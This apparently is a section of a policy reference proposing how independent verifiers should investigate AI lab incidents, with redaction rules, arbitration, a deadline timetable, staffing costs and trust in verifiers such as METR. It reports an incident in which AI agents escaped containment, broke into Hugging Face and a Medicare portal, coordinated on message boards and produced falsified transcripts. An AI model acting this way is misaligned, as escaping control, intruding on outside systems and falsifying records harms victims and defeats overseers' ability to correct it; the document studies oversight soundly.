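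The lab should be allowed to redact only details that would help an attacker, identify a private person or show a competitor how to build the model. It should not be able to remove the verdict on a claim or conceal that it had redacted something. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the best existing template, since they rule out removing evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable. If publication would expose an unfixed security flaw, the verifier should withhold that passage and publish the rest.

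The agreement should say who settles disputes over these limits. Transluce can take complaints to a committee of OpenAI's own board, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends arbitration. An arbitrator chosen by both sides in advance and already bound by a confidentiality agreement could read a disputed passage within two days. It is equally important to agree on what happens if the arbitrator hasn't decided by the deadline. The verifier would then publish with the passage blacked out, so the lab would gain nothing by dragging out the dispute.

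The last clause should say what the verifier will do if the lab refuses access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company denies access without good reason, and cites two financial auditing standards. Those standards are milder than the phrase suggests, because an auditor who can't get the evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't presume fraud. An AI verifier should similarly record that it could not determine whether the claim was true, and name what the lab withheld.

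Refusing access is stronger evidence against a lab that has already promised it, because an honest lab is less likely to refuse a request it accepted in advance. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's claim is false, and that a lab with a false claim would refuse access 60% of the time. If honest labs refuse half the time, because nobody ever agreed what was reasonable, a refusal raises the chance of a false claim only to about 23%. If honest labs refuse 10% of the time, because they accepted the request in advance, a refusal raises it to 60%.

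### A sample timetable

The following timetable is this reference's own construction, and no lab has adopted it. Time runs from the trigger.

| Deadline | The lab | The verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Preserves the records and the model; tells the verifier and any known victim | Confirms that it can act, or calls in its substitute |
| 48 hours | States its incident claims precisely and opens its records | Asks the victim for matching records |
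| 72 hours | Has had a few hours to correct factual errors | Publishes a first finding on each claim |
| 14 days | Supplies all relevant transcripts and traffic records | Begins measuring coverage |
| 30 days | Has had three days to comment | Publishes a preliminary report of the facts, with coverage |
| 90 days | Has had five days to comment | Publishes a final report on causes and decisions, or explains the delay |

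A day is enough for preservation and warnings, since OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models within about a day of noticing suspicious activity. OpenAI made its first public statement the next day, so a lab can reasonably say what it believes within 48 hours. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's new reporting law, which will require large labs to prepare an account by then anyway.

The 14-day deadline is based on METR's experience. METR asked OpenAI for broader data on 3 August and received it on 15 August, even though nobody had prepared for such a request. The 30-day deadline for a preliminary report follows the aviation rule. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so the 90 days for the final report is a target, which only the verifier should be able to extend.

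In the first finding, the verifier would mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or not yet determinable. After 72 hours, it might confirm that Larkfield's agent had logged in to the hosting firm's server, because both companies' records showed the login. If the firm's logs showed the agent reading a customer file that then appeared in the transcript, the verifier would mark the claim that the agent took no customer data as contradicted. It would mark the denial about other models as not yet determinable.

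Early findings can be wrong. For example, METR's first drafts missed the falsified transcripts. The verifier should confirm a claim at this stage only if records from two separate parties support it. If a claim is not yet determinable, the verifier should say which record is missing and who holds it. Otherwise, the verifier could use "not yet determinable" to avoid embarrassing the lab.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

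The result depends on when the agreement is triggered. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI missed chances to spot the activity as early as late May. The unauthorised internet access on 26 May should have met the trigger clause above, but staff who took it for a misbehaving test might not have invoked the agreement. The case for invoking it was much clearer by 5 July, when responders found that agents had administrator control of the software store. The latest possible trigger was on 20 July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

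| Step | If the clock started on 5 July | If it started on 20 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence preserved | 6 July | 21 July | OpenAI erased one message board on 6 July and copied its successor on 20 July |
| First public finding | 8 July | 23 July | None before 26 August |
| Full data | 19 July | 3 August | 15 August |
| Preliminary report | 4 August | 19 August | METR published on 26 August |
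| Final report | 3 October | 18 October | No known independent report on staff decisions by 5 December |

With the later start, the preliminary report would have appeared only a week before METR's. The larger gain would have come at the beginning. On 23 July, 34 days before METR published, a verifier could have used records from both companies to confirm that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The verifier would probably have marked OpenAI's assurance about its customers' data as not yet possible to determine. If OpenAI had claimed on 21 July that every model involved was shut down, the verifier's finding would have contradicted that claim, because the research models ran until 23 July.

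With the earlier start, a public finding would have been due the day before the first action in Hugging Face's log. The finding might not have prevented the attack, since the agreement would give the verifier no power to stop a test, but managers who had just restarted the tests would have faced questions from an outsider. It would also have shown why the third category, "not yet determinable", is useful. If OpenAI had said on 8 July that its agents had harmed nobody outside the company, the claim would have been false, because one of them had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June. But nobody knew this yet, so the third category would have been the correct verdict.

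The verifier could also have filled several other gaps by examining what staff knew in May and June, the damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the training that taught agents to collaborate. It could have run the internal-only model under supervision and investigated the four other platforms where, according to The Decoder, the agents had compromised credentials.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Job records and a few interviews might have shown whether the cause was a crash, a routine limit or someone at OpenAI who noticed the agents and stopped them a week before the company says it detected anything suspicious.

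Even with the agreement, the transcripts would still have been falsified, and investigators would still have relied on AI to read far more text than they could check. A trigger also works only if someone notices the event, so it would have helped in the Medicare case only once OpenAI found the breach, which it had recorded by 12 August. Under a 24-hour rule, Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

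### Are there enough verifiers?

Suppose a full inquiry takes four people 90 days, or about one person-year. Ten inquiries a year would then occupy ten people if the incidents were evenly spaced. Incidents in 2026 were not evenly spaced, and five overlapping inquiries would need twenty people at once. Each team would need experts in both model behaviour and computer intrusions.

Paying for such staff is easier, and AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. According to Kahn, AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 people over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, ten investigators would cost about $4.6 million a year. Each inquiry that used as much computing power as METR's would add another $4 million. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January, but it studies and promotes audits and does not intend to conduct them.

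Qualified people are harder to find. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Kahn adds that labs often hire away the few people who could audit them. Brundage proposes mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests training graduate students and other academics. That could supply people to read logs and repeat tests, but the person who signs the finding will need experience that few people outside the labs have. For the next year or so, verifiers will probably have to ration full inquiries.

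### Would people believe them?

METR is the most experienced candidate, and people distrust it for different reasons. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top labs. Critics also object to some METR staff's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

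Gyges reaches a similar conclusion from METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That standard is fair for the person leading an inquiry, but applying it to everyone on the team might leave nobody who could read the transcripts.

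There is also evidence of trust in METR. In September its president, Chris Painter, testified about AI agent incidents to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he thanks Hawley and Andy Kim, a senior Democrat on the subcommittee, for inviting him. Neither party treated METR as the other side's witness, though an invitation to testify is not an endorsement.

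The alternatives also have weaknesses. Some officials may find it easier to trust Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for clients, but it would need to show that it could interpret a model's reasoning. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would require each lab to reveal its secrets to a competitor. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. This body could investigate labs that had not signed an agreement, but voters who distrusted the government in power might not believe its findings.

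For the most disputed claims, two verifiers with different ties could examine the same records separately. If METR and a defence contractor both found that a lab's denial was false, critics of one would still have the other's finding to consider. If the two disagreed, they should publish the disagreement and the evidence behind it. There are too few verifiers to do this for every incident, so the second should check only the few claims most central to the public dispute.
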